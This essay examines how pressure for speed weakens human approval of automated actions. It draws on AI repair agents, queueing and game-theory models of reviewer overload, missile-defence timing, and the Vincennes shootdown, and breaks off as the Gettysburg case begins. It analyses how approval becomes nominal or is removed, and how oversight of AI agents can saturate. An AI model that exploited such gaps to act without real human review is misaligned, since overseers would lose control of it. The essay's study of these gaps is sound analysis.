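# Speed and human approval: what air defence, trading and cyber response show about AI systems that revise their own plans

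## What it means for a machine to need human approval

An approval step is a point where a machine that could act on its own must stop until a person agrees. Air defence crews, traders and the people who guard computer networks once made or approved each decision themselves. In all three fields, some of that control has since disappeared or changed form, partly because events moved faster than a person could respond. The same issue now arises for AI systems that write a plan, carry it out and revise it based on the result. If a person must approve each new plan, pressure for speed could lead operators to drop that requirement.

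In a replanning loop, an AI system plans, acts, checks the result and revises the plan. Microsoft's documentation for its Azure SRE Agent (SRE is site reliability engineering, the work of keeping online services running) describes a typical case. At 3:47 in the morning, an alert reports high memory use on a live service. The agent finds that memory use is at 94% and has been climbing since 1:30. It checks for recently installed code and finds none. It finds in its records that a restart fixed the same problem once before, so it proposes a restart. An engineer approves, the agent restarts the service, and memory use falls to 42%.

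*AI in SRE*, by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, describes AI Operator, a Google agent that keeps trying when its first repair fails. After each repair, it waits for a set period. If the alert has cleared, it stops. If the problem continues, it investigates again and forms a new strategy.

Such a loop can include an approval step at several points. Suppose the 3:47 restart fails, and the repair ends up taking three plans of four actions each. The engineer answers twelve requests if the agent must ask before every action, three if it must ask before every new plan, and one if it must ask only before the first plan. In the last case, she approves a restart and may learn only in the morning that the agent has since moved the service to larger machines and rerouted its traffic under two later plans that nobody saw. Approving every new plan takes much less of her time than approving every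 action, and a person still has to approve whatever the agent tries after a plan fails.

How long she has to answer depends on the decision window, which runs from learning that someone must decide to the last moment when the decision can still have an effect. Here the window starts with the alert and ends when the service runs out of memory and crashes. A second plan has its own window, which is often shorter because the fault kept growing while the first plan was failing.

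### In the loop, on the loop, and approval given beforehand

The usual terms for human approval come from the debate over weapons. *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015) classifies machines by what the person can still do.

With a human in the loop, the machine takes an action only if a person approves it. A repair agent, for example, posts its evidence with Approve and Deny buttons, then waits for an engineer to respond. If the engineer misses the message, the agent does not act and the service keeps failing.

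With a human on the loop, the machine acts unless a person stops it in time. This arrangement is also called a veto or supervisory control. For example, if an agent announces that it will restart a service in two minutes and the engineer sleeps through the message, the restart goes ahead. Google gives its engineers a "Red Button" of this sort, which pauses every action its agents have under way and can block new ones. A veto is useful only if the person has time to use it. If the restart begins in the same second as the announcement, the engineer cannot prevent it.

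Scharre and Horowitz call a machine "out of the loop" when people cannot intervene at all. The label covers both unrestricted machines and carefully restricted ones. Authorisation in advance describes the second case, in which a person sets the conditions and limits beforehand and the machine acts within them without further approval. For example, an engineer might write a rule that lets an agent restart a service if its memory use passes 90% at night, at most twice, and touch nothing else. The agent can then restart the service while she sleeps. Google lets AI Operator work this way on minor incidents but requires an engineer's consent for critical operations. Google's safety software can also tighten these limits automatically. If an agent submits a request to act alone and the software detects raised risk or something abnormal in the live systems, it holds the action and sends a person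 an approval request.

Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, would now drop terms such as "in the loop" because nobody knows which loop a speaker means. He worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote the US policy on autonomous weapons in 2023. Some missiles pick out their own targets after launch and cannot be called back. No person is in the loop for that final choice, but a commander authorised the use of force and an operator fired the missile. Horowitz prefers to speak of human judgement over the use of force. He is right about the confusion, but "human judgement" is broad enough to cover both an engineer who looks at a specific restart before approving it and a manager who approved a general policy months earlier, even though they knew very different things when they agreed.

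Any of these terms also needs a task attached to it. Scharre and Horowitz call it meaningless to describe a machine as autonomous without saying at what, and point out that a toaster and a landmine both run without human intervention once someone has set them. According to Microsoft's page on the repair agent's "run modes", the Approve and Deny buttons in Review mode appear only for changes to the customer's cloud infrastructure. The agent sends emails and queries outside data sources without such a prompt, and it will not carry out deletions in any mode. In Review mode, then, a human is in the loop for restarts but not for emails. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, still finds no agreement among weapons specialists on what "autonomous weapons" means, eleven years after Scharre and Horowitz made the same complaint.

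Wherever the approval comes in the process, it can be nominal, meaning that a person formally consents but lacks the time, information or skill to judge the action. The engineer might be half asleep when she approves her sixth request of the night. She might be alert but receive a recommendation to restart with no supporting evidence. Or she might have the evidence but no longer be able to tell a good diagnosis from a bad one, because she has not repaired this service by hand for two years.

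*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) collects evidence that people who must approve one prompt after another from current AI agents stop paying close attention to what they approve, which researchers call approval fatigue. An older worry is that operators also lose skill. Mitchell and colleagues trace it to Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper on the "ironies of automation", which argued that the more a machine does, the less practice its operator has for when she must step in.

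Nominal approval is hard to detect from outside. Microsoft's agent logs each repair with its time, trigger and result, but a considered approval and an inattentive one can look identical in such a log. To tell them apart, Mitchell and colleagues suggest measuring whether reviewers spend less and less time on each request while approving as many as ever, or planting known errors in the agent's proposals and counting how many the reviewers catch.

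### Four things that "gave way" can mean

If a company once required an engineer to approve every restart, a later report that the requirement gave way under pressure for speed could describe any of four quite different histories.

The company may have abolished the requirement for human approval. It removed the rule without replacing it with another human decision, and the agent now restarts whatever it decides needs restarting.

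The system may have turned the engineer's right of consent into a veto. She still receives every message and can still stop every restart, but if she doesn't reply, the system now goes ahead instead of waiting. On a quiet afternoon, when she is paying attention, the two rules produce much the same results. If she is asleep at 3:47 in the morning, the restart happens under the new rule but not under the old one.

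A person may have given approval earlier, in a more general decision. Microsoft recommends that customers start in Review mode, watch the agent's proposals for two to four weeks, and then switch the kinds of incident whose fixes they "consistently approve" to Autonomous mode, in which the agent acts at once and reports afterwards. One decision about a type of restart then replaces a few dozen decisions about particular restarts. Although the engineer is no longer woken to approve each one, she loses the chance to notice an incident that resembles the others but has a different cause.

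This advice is flawed because an engineer who consistently approves everything unread leaves the same record as one whose agent is always right. Before Google lets an agent act alone, it asks for a sustained success rate on past incidents for which human experts have verified the correct repair. That is a better test, but it only partly solves the problem, since some of the verified answers come from on-duty engineers who accept, change or reject a repair record drafted by the system.

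Finally, the approval step may still exist but no longer check anything. The engineer still taps the button, so after an accident an investigator would be told, truthfully, that a human approved the action. Speed can cause this as surely as it can cause the step to be abolished, because a person with ten seconds to judge twenty minutes of machine analysis has little choice except to trust it.

Removing approval is sometimes hard to distinguish from moving it earlier. Someone always switches the machine on, and on a generous reading that person has approved everything it then does. A fair test is whether the person who gave the earlier authorisation could have roughly foreseen what the machine would do. Microsoft lists Autonomous as the default setting for a new incident response plan, although it recommends Review for incidents on live systems. A customer who never changes the default may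 therefore have authorised many actions without considering them.

AI agents that replan make the test harder to pass. Someone who authorises a fixed script knows which action will follow. Microsoft presents its agent as an improvement on scripts because it may respond to the same symptom with a restart one time and added capacity another. The person who authorises such an agent in advance has to set limits on actions she cannot list. Google deals with this by keeping the limits outside the agent. Separate software that follows fixed rules checks each proposed action before it is carried out, without relying on the agent's reasoning.

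### Why the matter is in dispute

People disagree about whether competition will eliminate human approval. A firm or an army whose machine waits for a person to approve its actions can lose to a rival whose machine does not. Some therefore expect approval steps to disappear wherever rivals compete on speed. Others argue that few decisions are that urgent, and that the delay is worthwhile if the person chooses well.

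Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) takes a position between the two. He wrote it at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, when most discussion of very advanced AI pictured a single agent pursuing its own goals. Drexler proposed that developers instead build a large collection of AI services, each with a bounded task, and that people direct the whole. He called this scheme comprehensive AI services. His model for a service is translation, which takes in a text, returns a text and is then finished. The collection would include services that develop new services, so in his view it could do anything the single agent could.

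People can direct such a collection without taking part in every process. Drexler distinguishes participation, guidance and monitoring. In participation, a person acts within a process and may slow it down. In guidance, people set the objectives and assess the results, and in monitoring, they watch for danger so that they can intervene. He argues that guidance and monitoring can happen outside the process without slowing it. However, he makes that claim about basic research on AI methods and sets aside systems that act directly on the world, where he expects many applications to need extensive human involvement. A repair agent on a live service acts directly on the world, so his claim does not cover it.

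Drexler expects machines to take over fast tactical choices, such as those in missile guidance and financial trading. He thinks the need for speed puts little pressure on people to hand over strategic decisions, because quality matters more there and an AI system that can make an excellent decision could also offer a person several excellent options. Even a hurried leader, he writes, could scan the menu and choose quickly by instinct. This is less reassuring than he intends, because picking by instinct from a list one has no time to examine comes close to nominal approval, and the safety of the result then depends on whoever, or whatever, drew up the list.

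One way to keep the kind of direction Drexler wants is to have a person make decisions between planning cycles. His later essay *Framework for a Hypercapable World* describes this arrangement. Competing AI models generate plans, people choose among them with advice from other AI systems, specialised systems carry out bounded pieces of the chosen plan, and the results are used to revise it. In an essay on what he calls open agencies, Drexler finds this scheme best suited to work such as building a factory or developing a drug. He allows that a single agent may serve perfectly well for driving a car or playing a board game, where decisions follow one another quickly. Repairing a software service lies somewhere between driving a car and building a factory, as does much of the work that companies now hand to AI agents, and his argument gives no clear prediction for that middle range.

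Three fields offer some evidence because people in each have already had to decide what to do when machines act faster than they can. In air and missile defence, a crew may have minutes or seconds to judge whether an approaching object is hostile. A wrong judgement can result in a missile strike or fratricide, the military term for destroying one's own or allied forces by mistake. Crews rely partly on IFF (identification friend or foe), a radio query that an aircraft's transponder answers with a code. In high-frequency trading, computers buy and sell within small fractions of a second, and markets use circuit breakers, rules that automatically pause trading when prices move too far or too fast. In automated cyber response, software can disconnect a suspect computer from its network before an analyst looks at it.

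The human role varied across these fields and between systems within a single field. On the cruiser USS Vincennes, a person had to decide to fire, while Patriot missile batteries had a mode in which the crew could only veto firing.

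## How much time an approval step needs

Speed puts pressure on approval steps in different ways. A ship's officer may have only seconds to approve a shot because the incoming missile is fast and already close. An engineer may have an hour to answer each repair request but still fall behind because a new one arrives every minute. A firm with no deadline or backlog may still drop its approval step because a competitor has dropped its own and now acts first. Extra staff would help the engineer but not the officer, who needs earlier warning or a decision made in advance. The firm needs a rule that also binds its competitor, or some other reason why it would not gain by dropping the step.

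### How fast people react and how fast they judge

People take about a quarter of a second to press a button in response to a signal. In *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time* (Woods, Wyma and colleagues, 2015), 1,469 New Zealand adults clicked a mouse whenever a bull's-eye appeared on a screen. They took 231 milliseconds on average, or 213 after the researchers subtracted the delay in the monitor and mouse. Age made little difference, adding about half a millisecond per year. In *Stimulus-dependent deliberation process leading to a specific motor action*, people took about 265 milliseconds to press a key in response to an arrow.

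Judging an ambiguous case takes far longer. *Integrated Ship Defense* (Prengaman, Wetzlar and Bailey, 2001) gives the time for a manual decision about an incoming missile as "typically 15 s", some 65 times the reaction time that Woods and colleagues measured. The three engineers worked on the US Navy's Ship Self-Defense System, which links a ship's radars to its guns, missiles and decoys. A radar contact might be an enemy missile, an echo from the sea or an allied aircraft. The 15 seconds is a designer's working figure rather than a laboratory result, and a hard case could easily take longer.

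An officer with between a quarter of a second and 15 seconds to respond has time to press the button but not to judge what she is approving. A navy could still require approval in that range, but the approval would be only nominal.

### A deadline set by physics or an attacker

For a ship under missile attack, the decision window is whatever remains after the machinery has taken its share of the time:

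decision window = (detection range − minimum intercept range) / target speed − tracking time − interceptor flight time

The first term is the time the missile takes to fly from where radar first detects it to the closest point at which the ship can safely destroy it. The officer's time to decide is what remains after subtracting the time needed to track the missile accurately enough to shoot at it and the time the interceptor needs to reach it.

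A ship's radar can detect a sea-skimming missile only at short range, because the curve of the Earth hides the missile until it is near. The maximum range is about 4.12(√h1 + √h2) kilometres, where h1 and h2 are the heights of the antenna and the missile in metres. The factor 4.12 allows for the air bending radar waves slightly downwards. With an antenna at 15 metres and a missile at 5 metres, the range is about 25 kilometres. Suppose the ship must intercept the missile at 5 kilometres, tracking takes 10 seconds and the interceptor flies for 6 seconds.

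| Missile speed | Flight from 25 km to 5 km | Tracking and interceptor flight | Left for the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 m/s (just below the speed of sound) | 67 s | 16 s | 51 s |
| 900 m/s (over 2.5 times the speed of sound) | 22 s | 16 s | 6 s |

Tripling the missile's speed cuts the time left for a human decision to about an eighth, because the machine steps still take 16 seconds. A 15-second decision fits as long as the missile flies slower than about 650 metres per second. An attacker with a faster missile can therefore leave the defender too little time for human approval, even if the defender's equipment and rules stay the same.

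These figures are close to the Navy's own. A training text for its fire-control crews, *Ship Self-Defense System (SSDS)*, gives less than a minute between detecting an anti-ship cruise missile and engaging it. Prengaman and colleagues work through a harsher case, in which the radar detects the missile only 10 nautical miles (about 18.5 kilometres) away and the missile, travelling half a nautical mile each second, hits the ship 20 seconds later. A 15-second decision would leave five seconds for everything else, so they conclude that nobody can approve each shot.

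Earlier detection would help, but a second officer would not, because two people cannot judge one contact in half the time. Doubling the antenna's height to 30 metres extends the range to about 32 kilometres and adds 7 seconds against the faster missile, which still leaves less than 15 seconds. A powerful enough radar on an aircraft at 3,000 metres could detect the same missile from about 235 kilometres, and if the aircraft passed its data to the ship, the officer would have roughly four minutes.

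When the missile can't be detected any earlier, the remaining option is to authorise the response in advance. In the Ship Self-Defense System, officers do this by approving "doctrine statements", which they assign to sectors around the ship. One example from Prengaman and colleagues lets the system fire up to two missiles by itself at an unidentified airborne contact that radar has tracked at 500 knots or more and that has failed one IFF query. Officers can also choose a "Sensitive" setting, which lets the system fire on weaker evidence than "Normal" does, with a somewhat higher risk of firing at a false contact or a friendly one.

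The designers also limited how often the system may be wrong. It may recommend that an operator fire at a false target at most once in x hours, where x is classified. In normal automatic operation, it may launch a missile at a false target at most once in 100x hours. For quick-reaction automatic fire, when people have the least time to catch a mistake, the limit returns to once in x hours, so the Navy tolerates more mistakes there than in normal automatic operation.

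Cowen and Williams (2021), in *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, would require active consent except where the time available is close to zero. They argue that an operator who must agree to each step stays engaged, while one who only watches for exceptions comes to trust the machine too readily. Under their rule, the slower missile in the table would need an officer's consent and the faster one would not, because an officer can judge a single contact in 51 seconds but not in 6. The printed doctrine statement would authorise automatic fire at both, since both exceed its threshold of 500 knots (about 257 metres per second). The slower missile's speed alone does not make automatic fire necessary, although a crew might want it if radar picks the missile up late or several arrive together.

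### More requests than one person can review

A backlog can make an approval step fail even when no single request is urgent. The key quantity is load, which is the arrival rate multiplied by the review time. If 40 requests arrive each hour and each review takes a minute, the reviewer is busy for 40 minutes of the hour, a load of two thirds.

The simplest model of a queue has one reviewer, requests that arrive at random, and review times that vary at random around an average. Course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare derive the mean time a request spends in such a queue, including the review itself, as 1/(µ − λ). Here λ is the number of requests that arrive per minute and µ is the number the reviewer could finish per minute if she never ran out of work. Because the review time is 1/µ and the load is λ/µ, the result can also be written as:

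mean time per request = review time / (1 − load)

With one-minute reviews and 40 requests an hour, each request takes 3 minutes on average, including the wait. At 55 an hour the average is 12 minutes, and at 59 it is a full hour. At 60 the backlog grows without limit, because the reviewer can finish 60 an hour only if she always has a request in front of her. When requests arrive slowly she sits idle, and she cannot get those minutes back when the next cluster arrives. A manager who sees her busy for 55 minutes in the hour might think she has room for five more requests, but those would bring the rate to 60.

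Approval times also vary widely around these averages. If an approval is useless after ten minutes, about 4% of requests take too long when 40 arrive per hour, and about 43% do when 55 arrive.

The cheapest way to clear the queue is to review faster. At 60 requests an hour, cutting the review from a minute to 30 seconds halves the load, and each request then takes one minute on average instead of waiting in an ever longer line. The price is scrutiny. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, model people who check drafts produced by AI tools, and assume that the chance of an error surviving a review of length r is

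p(r) = p∞ + (p0 − p∞)e^(−κr)

where p0 is the chance of an error before any review, p∞ is the part that no amount of review would remove, and κ measures the reviewer's skill. Early review catches the easy errors, and each further minute catches fewer.

Suppose one request in twenty is bad, enough review time would expose every bad request, and one minute exposes 90% of them. Under this formula, half a minute exposes 68%. Three bad requests arrive each hour, so cutting the reviewer's time per request from a minute to half a minute raises the number of bad requests she approves from about one every three hours to almost one an hour.

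Missed errors may also create work later. If the same reviewer has to repair them and each repair takes ten minutes, the faster reviews still save time, because reviewing and repairs together take about 40 minutes in the hour. If each repair takes an hour, repairs add about 57 minutes to the 30 minutes of reviewing. She then has 87 minutes of work in every hour, more than the 78 she would have had with careful one-minute reviews.

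Bartolucci and Vivo also show that a busy reviewer can have good reason to skip some checks. Let π be the chance, judged at a glance, that a draft contains an error, and let K be the loss if the error gets through. The first moments of review reduce the expected loss at a rate of κπK, but each unit of the reviewer's time also causes a loss of θ by delaying everyone else in the queue. Checking is worth starting only if κπK is greater than θ, so she approves any draft whose π is below θ/(κK) without reading it. As the queue lengthens, θ rises and so does this threshold. In their worked example, a larger share of risky drafts raises the threshold from about 11% to about 33%, so she stops checking drafts with a 30% chance of error just when such drafts become more common. These numbers come from a model, not from observing people at work, but they show that scrutiny can fall even when the reviewer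 is neither tired nor careless.

A second reviewer solves the problem without that sacrifice. If two people shared the 60 requests and spent a full minute on each, the mean time per request would fall to 80 seconds. *SARC* (Besanson, 2026) gives further options for when the average wait exceeds the time in which someone could still undo the action. An organisation can change the rule that decides which actions need approval, forbid a class of actions, or treat silence as refusal. In Besanson's example, the software holds any purchase order of €50,000 or more for ten minutes and cancels it if no manager has answered. These remedies matter more as AI agents begin to send requests faster than people can read them, which *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls oversight saturation.

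Refusal by default works for a purchase order, because a late order usually does little harm, but not for a ship under attack, where refusing to fire means letting the missile through.

A deadline and a backlog can also occur together. Against one missile at 300 metres per second, the officer in the earlier example has 51 seconds and needs 15 to judge it. If four such missiles appear at once and she judges them one at a time, she finishes the third after 45 seconds but would need 60 to finish the fourth. A second officer would help here, but not against a single missile at 900 metres per second.

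### A rival who gains by acting first

Competition can remove an approval step that people would otherwise have ample time to carry out. In a trading race, for example, a firm loses if its order arrives second, however short the delay. The time available for approval therefore shrinks whenever a rival gets faster.

Suppose that two firms, A and B, each decide whether to keep human approval. The figures are profits in millions.

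| | B keeps approval | B drops approval |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps approval | A earns 3, B earns 3 | A earns 1, B earns 4 |
| A drops approval | A earns 4, B earns 1 | A earns 2, B earns 2 |

If B keeps approval, A earns 4 by dropping its own and 3 by keeping it. If B drops approval, A earns 2 by dropping its own and 1 by keeping it. A therefore does better by dropping approval whatever B does, and the same holds for B. In this prisoner's dilemma, both drop approval and earn 2 each, although each would have earned 3 if both had kept it. Neither gains a lead, and both now suffer from errors that a person would have caught.

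*GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, includes a game much like this one. Two dominant AI companies choose between phasing in automation, with protections for human workers, and automating everything at once. If only one automates everything at once, it captures the market, but if both do, the resulting unrest and emergency bans leave them worse off than if both had gone slowly.

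The argument holds only while the payoffs keep this order, and the cost of a firm's own errors can change it. Suppose a firm without human approval loses an extra 1.5 million a year on average to mistakes it must pay for itself. If B keeps approval, A then earns 2.5 million by dropping it and 3 million by keeping it. If B drops approval, A earns 0.5 million by dropping it and 1 million by keeping it. Keeping approval is now the better choice whatever B does. The same is true for any extra loss above 1 million, provided it falls on the firm that dropped approval. If customers or bystanders bear the loss, the payoffs in the original table still apply.

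*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) uses a game with a similar structure, in which two companies race to develop AI. A safe move advances a company by 1 and an unsafe move by 1.5. The unsafe move also has a higher payoff in every round, whatever the other company does. A company's only reason to choose the safe move is that its unsafe moves build up a risk that it bears itself.

An enforceable rule can also change the payoffs. A fine of more than 1 million for dropping approval works in the same way as the cost of errors, if violators are certain to pay it. If inspectors catch only half of them, the fine must exceed 2 million. Enforcement is harder in practice, because a firm can comply in name only by keeping the approval button but giving its reviewers two seconds per request.

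Feldman, Dant and Massey (2019) predict in *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems* that rivalry between armed forces will lead to fully automated weapons, "barring regulation by treaty". Such a treaty would be another example of an enforceable rule. They expect each success to reduce the person's role, first to supervisor and then to "killswitch operator". They give less weight to the harm a force suffers from its own errors, even though they cite friendly-fire losses involving Patriot missiles as an example of too much trust in a machine. The risk of shooting down its own aircraft gives a force a reason to keep human approval even if its enemy does not.

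## Warships that kept the human decision: Vincennes in 1988 and Gettysburg in 2024

On 3 July 1988 the captain of the American cruiser USS Vincennes approved a missile launch that killed some 290 people aboard an Iranian airliner. On 22 December 2024 the captain of another cruiser, USS Gettysburg, approved launches at two US Navy jets that were returning to the aircraft carrier his ship was guarding. Both cruisers used the Aegis combat system, which automates much of air defence, but a person still decided whether to fire, despite the pressure for speed. That approval step did not prevent the mistake on either ship.

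### What Aegis did and what it left to people

Aegis joins a ship's radar, computers, screens and missile launchers into one system. The radar follows many aircraft and missiles at once. The computers give each contact a track number and record its position, course, speed, altitude and replies to identification friend or foe (IFF) signals. Officers see the tracks as symbols on screens in the combat information center, the room from which they direct the ship in combat, and a data link shares the tracks with other ships. Once someone orders a shot, Aegis guides the missile to the target. Aegis also has automatic modes, but people decided to fire the shots described here.

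In 1988, Aegis could not identify the type of aircraft it was tracking. Radar operators on Vincennes could not tell a large aircraft from a small one, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his endorsement of the inquiry that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify aircraft types, and that identifying them was "still a matter for human judgment".

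Several people agreed to the shot. The captain of Vincennes, Will Rogers, turned the firing key himself. Before that, a missile operator had asked for spoken confirmation of the order, and Rogers's superior, Rear Admiral Anthony Less, had consented by radio, provided the ship warned the aircraft first. Less was in Bahrain without a usable live data link. He approved shooting down an Iranian F-14 fighter because Vincennes had reported one, and since he could not check the report, his approval was nominal, however conscientiously he gave it.

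### Seven minutes in the Persian Gulf

Iran Air Flight 655 left Bandar Abbas 27 minutes late for a short trip to Dubai. Iranian military aircraft used the same airport, and the US Navy had recently warned Vincennes that F-14s had moved there. The airliner flew almost straight towards Vincennes, which was exchanging fire with Iranian gunboats. Fogarty's investigators reconstructed the flight from the ship's data tapes and the crew's testimony.

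| Distance from Vincennes (nautical miles) | Altitude on the ship's tapes (feet) | Events on board |
|---|---|---|
| 47 | just after take-off | Radar detects the airliner |
| 34 | about 6,200 | An operator reports a military IFF code and a possible F-14 |
| 28 | about 7,000 | Vincennes tells Less it will fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turns away |
| 20 | about 10,000 | Rogers holds fire, and the crew aims a fire-control radar at the aircraft |
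| 15 | about 11,000 | Altitude reports to Rogers are still correct, but reports of a descent soon follow |
| 10 | 12,950 | The first missile leaves the launcher |
| 8 | 13,500 | The missile hits |

General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, counted 7 minutes and 5 seconds from first detection to the decision to fire. Fogarty's timeline puts the missile's impact at 7 minutes and 8 seconds, so the decision must have come somewhat earlier than Crist thought. By Fogarty's reckoning, Rogers learned of a possible threat only about 3 minutes and 40 seconds before he decided. Crist judged that Rogers really had less than a minute to decide, once the aircraft was approaching the ten-mile mark.

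Even one minute is four times the 15 seconds that Prengaman and colleagues allow for a manual decision about a radar contact. But their figure applies to an officer who can attend to that contact. Rogers was mainly watching the gunboats, which he considered the more immediate danger. One of his two main guns had jammed with a shell in it, and the ship turned sharply at 30 knots to keep the other pointed at the boats, throwing books and loose equipment to the floor. He also had to keep track of a helicopter that had come under fire, an Iranian patrol aircraft to the west and the two other American warships under his command. He was in the position of a reviewer who has too many requests and a deadline on one of them.

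Rogers coped by delegating through what the navy calls command by negation, in which subordinates go ahead unless the captain objects. He still made the decision to fire himself, but he relied on a spoken summary from an air-defence adviser beside him to know what the aircraft was doing.

### A stray code and a descent that never happened

One of the summary's two serious errors came from IFF. Transponders can reply in several modes. Mode II is for military aircraft, while both civilian and military aircraft use Mode III. Flight 655 sent the Mode III code 6760 from take-off until the missile struck. It could not have sent a Mode II code, because Airbus had never delivered an aircraft with Mode II equipment.

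The sailor identifying aircraft used a separate panel that accepted transponder replies only from a chosen band of distance, called the range gate. He selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. Its symbol moved towards the ship, but the range gate stayed on the airfield because an operator had to move it by hand. The panel then displayed a Mode II reply, 1100, which American intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s.

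Fogarty concluded that the reply could have come from a military aircraft parked at Bandar Abbas. Weather that morning had created a duct, a layer of air that traps radio waves and carries them unusually far, so a signal from the ground could have reached the ship. The main Aegis computers, which match each IFF reply to a track, never recorded a Mode II code for the airliner. The sailor still announced a possible F-14 over the ship's internal circuit, and a colleague attached that label to the airliner's symbol on the large screens. One officer jumped up and called out that it might be a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him.

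The other error was about altitude. The airliner climbed throughout, and its last IFF altitude report, three seconds before impact, was 12,900 feet. Yet a petty officer who coordinated track information began telling the command team that it was descending. He was convinced that an F-14 was attacking and that his superiors were too absorbed in the gunboats to notice, so he used every gap on the circuit to warn them. Crew members recalled that he was shouting by the end. Three others on watch supported his account, although they may not have reached it independently.

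The petty officer's own console showed the airliner climbing. Fogarty asked a navy psychiatrist and a physiologist how the man could have reported a descent, and they suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person under stress may unconsciously distort new evidence to fit what they already expect. The report also gives a simpler explanation, that he may have called out only the shrinking distance, which listeners took for altitude, or confused the two numbers on his screen. Several sailors later remembered an altitude of about 7,800 feet near the time of launch, and Fogarty traced one such recollection to the altitude of the airliner as it fell to the sea, 33 seconds after the missile hit.

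The large screens in front of Rogers could not show altitude in real time, but his adviser had a smaller display that did. The adviser passed on the report without checking that display, which would have exposed the mistake. He later testified that he had reacted to people he knew to be reliable rather than to data. Crist faulted him for this and issued a letter of censure, which the Secretary of Defense withdrew on Crowe's advice.

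Fogarty judged that if Rogers had relied only on information from the Aegis computers, he "might not have engaged" the aircraft. In the same report, Fogarty found that Rogers had acted prudently on the information he received. Both findings can be true because Rogers had no good reason to know that his team's account differed from the ship's data. Whether the approver behaved reasonably is therefore a weak test of an approval step, since Rogers could behave reasonably and still approve something that the ship's own records contradicted.

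### Whether the errors decided the outcome

Crowe thought they probably did not. Without the F-14 label, he argued, the contact would have kept its earlier designation of "unidentified assumed hostile", and Rogers would have had to treat it much the same. An attacker could also send a civilian code or no code at all, and an aircraft at 13,000 feet and nine miles away could still have dived to attack. Crowe gave more weight to facts that no one had misread: the aircraft had come from an airfield that the military used, it was heading for the ship during a gun battle, it did not answer warnings, and it gave off no identifying radar signals.

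His argument rests on the default that an aircraft had to prove itself friendly. A U.S. Naval Institute (1989) article explained that aircraft had long carried this burden, and that a ship would almost certainly treat one that failed to meet it as hostile. Flight 655 had little chance of meeting it. Its pilot was climbing while talking to two control centres, so he was probably not listening to the distress frequency on which Vincennes sent its warnings. Even if he was, most of the warnings did not make clear which aircraft they were for. He also could not be expected to react to the ship's fire-control radar, because airliners do not normally carry equipment that detects it. The aircraft's silence was therefore poor evidence of an attack, since an innocent airliner was likely to be silent too.

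Crist placed more weight on the altitude reports and thought the last one, that the aircraft was descending rapidly towards the ship, "may have been pivotal". The sequence of events partly supports this. At 20 miles Rogers already believed that he faced an F-14, and his adviser wanted to fire, but he waited because the ship had detected no matching radar emissions. What changed before he decided to fire was that the aircraft came closer and people began to say it was diving. By Crowe's own account, only 20 to 30 seconds passed between the first report of a descent and the decision. Nobody can now separate the effect of the false reports from that of the shrinking distance, and Rogers testified that altitude was one piece of information among many.

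A nearby frigate, USS Sides, received much the same tracks over the data link, and its captain, David Carlson, judged the aircraft to be no threat. In an account published five years after the shootdown, he told the U.S. Naval Institute that the aircraft was slow and climbing, that it gave off no radar signals, and that no F-14 had ever attacked a ship. The comparison is imperfect because the airliner was due to pass almost directly over Vincennes but to one side of the frigate. Still, it shows that an experienced officer could reach the right answer in the time available, even though he too believed the aircraft was an F-14.

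Carlson, 18 miles from Vincennes, did not pass his doubts to Rogers, so they had no effect on the decision to fire. He held back partly because he assumed that a cruiser with Aegis and an intelligence team on board must know something he did not. Some of his own crew identified the civilian IFF code at almost the same moment as Vincennes fired, but he did not learn this until minutes after the airliner had fallen into the sea.

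He also blamed Rogers's aggressiveness. His own crew had already nicknamed Vincennes "Robocruiser" after an encounter with an Iranian warship a month earlier. According to the Institute, on the day of the shootdown Rogers chased the gunboats at top speed for half an hour and entered Iranian waters, and the boats turned towards him only after he had permission to fire. Rogers denied that his ship had entered Iranian waters. Crowe, who had defended him in 1988, conceded to Congress in 1992 that the ship's data showed it had.

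If this criticism is right, Rogers caused part of the time pressure himself. At 30 knots, a ship covers 15 nautical miles in half an hour. Had Vincennes been 15 miles further back along the airliner's path, Flight 655, flying about six miles a minute, would have taken over two minutes longer to come within ten miles of the ship. Rogers would also have had fewer boats to watch. Fogarty and the officers who endorsed his report wrote at length about the few minutes before the launch but did not ask whether a slower approach would have lengthened them. They also had other concerns, including the Iraqi attack on the frigate USS Stark a year earlier, from which captains in the Gulf had learned the danger of waiting.

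Others have looked for the cause in track numbers. Vincennes first listed the airliner as track 4474, then switched to 4131, the number Sides had given it. Rogers later claimed that 4474 reappeared on his screens, assigned to a distant American attack aircraft, and that this added to his sense of an incoming threat. Fogarty's report states that no two aircraft shared the number 4131, and that a "track crossover" over the data link therefore did not occur. That finding does not settle what happened to 4474. The report also records that an operator on Vincennes selected track 4474 for five seconds when it was 110 miles away, about two minutes before the launch.

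The Institute's article rejects Rogers's claim because he had announced his intention to fire before 4474 could have reappeared. The old number therefore did not prompt the announcement, but it could still have affected his final decision, since he held fire at 20 miles and decided only later. Still, the shootdown can be explained without it, because people who had the correct track selected were already wrongly reporting that the aircraft was descending.

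### Gettysburg and the jets returning to Truman

Gettysburg had much better equipment in 2024 than Vincennes had in 1988. The War Zone's *F/A-18F Shot Down By Friendly Cruiser* reports that it was the first cruiser of its class to complete a deep modernisation, which included significant upgrades to its air defences. In December 2024 it was the air-defence command ship for the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. Houthi forces in Yemen were firing drones and missiles at ships there, and Fortune (2024) reported that such attacks had at times left sailors "just seconds" to decide.

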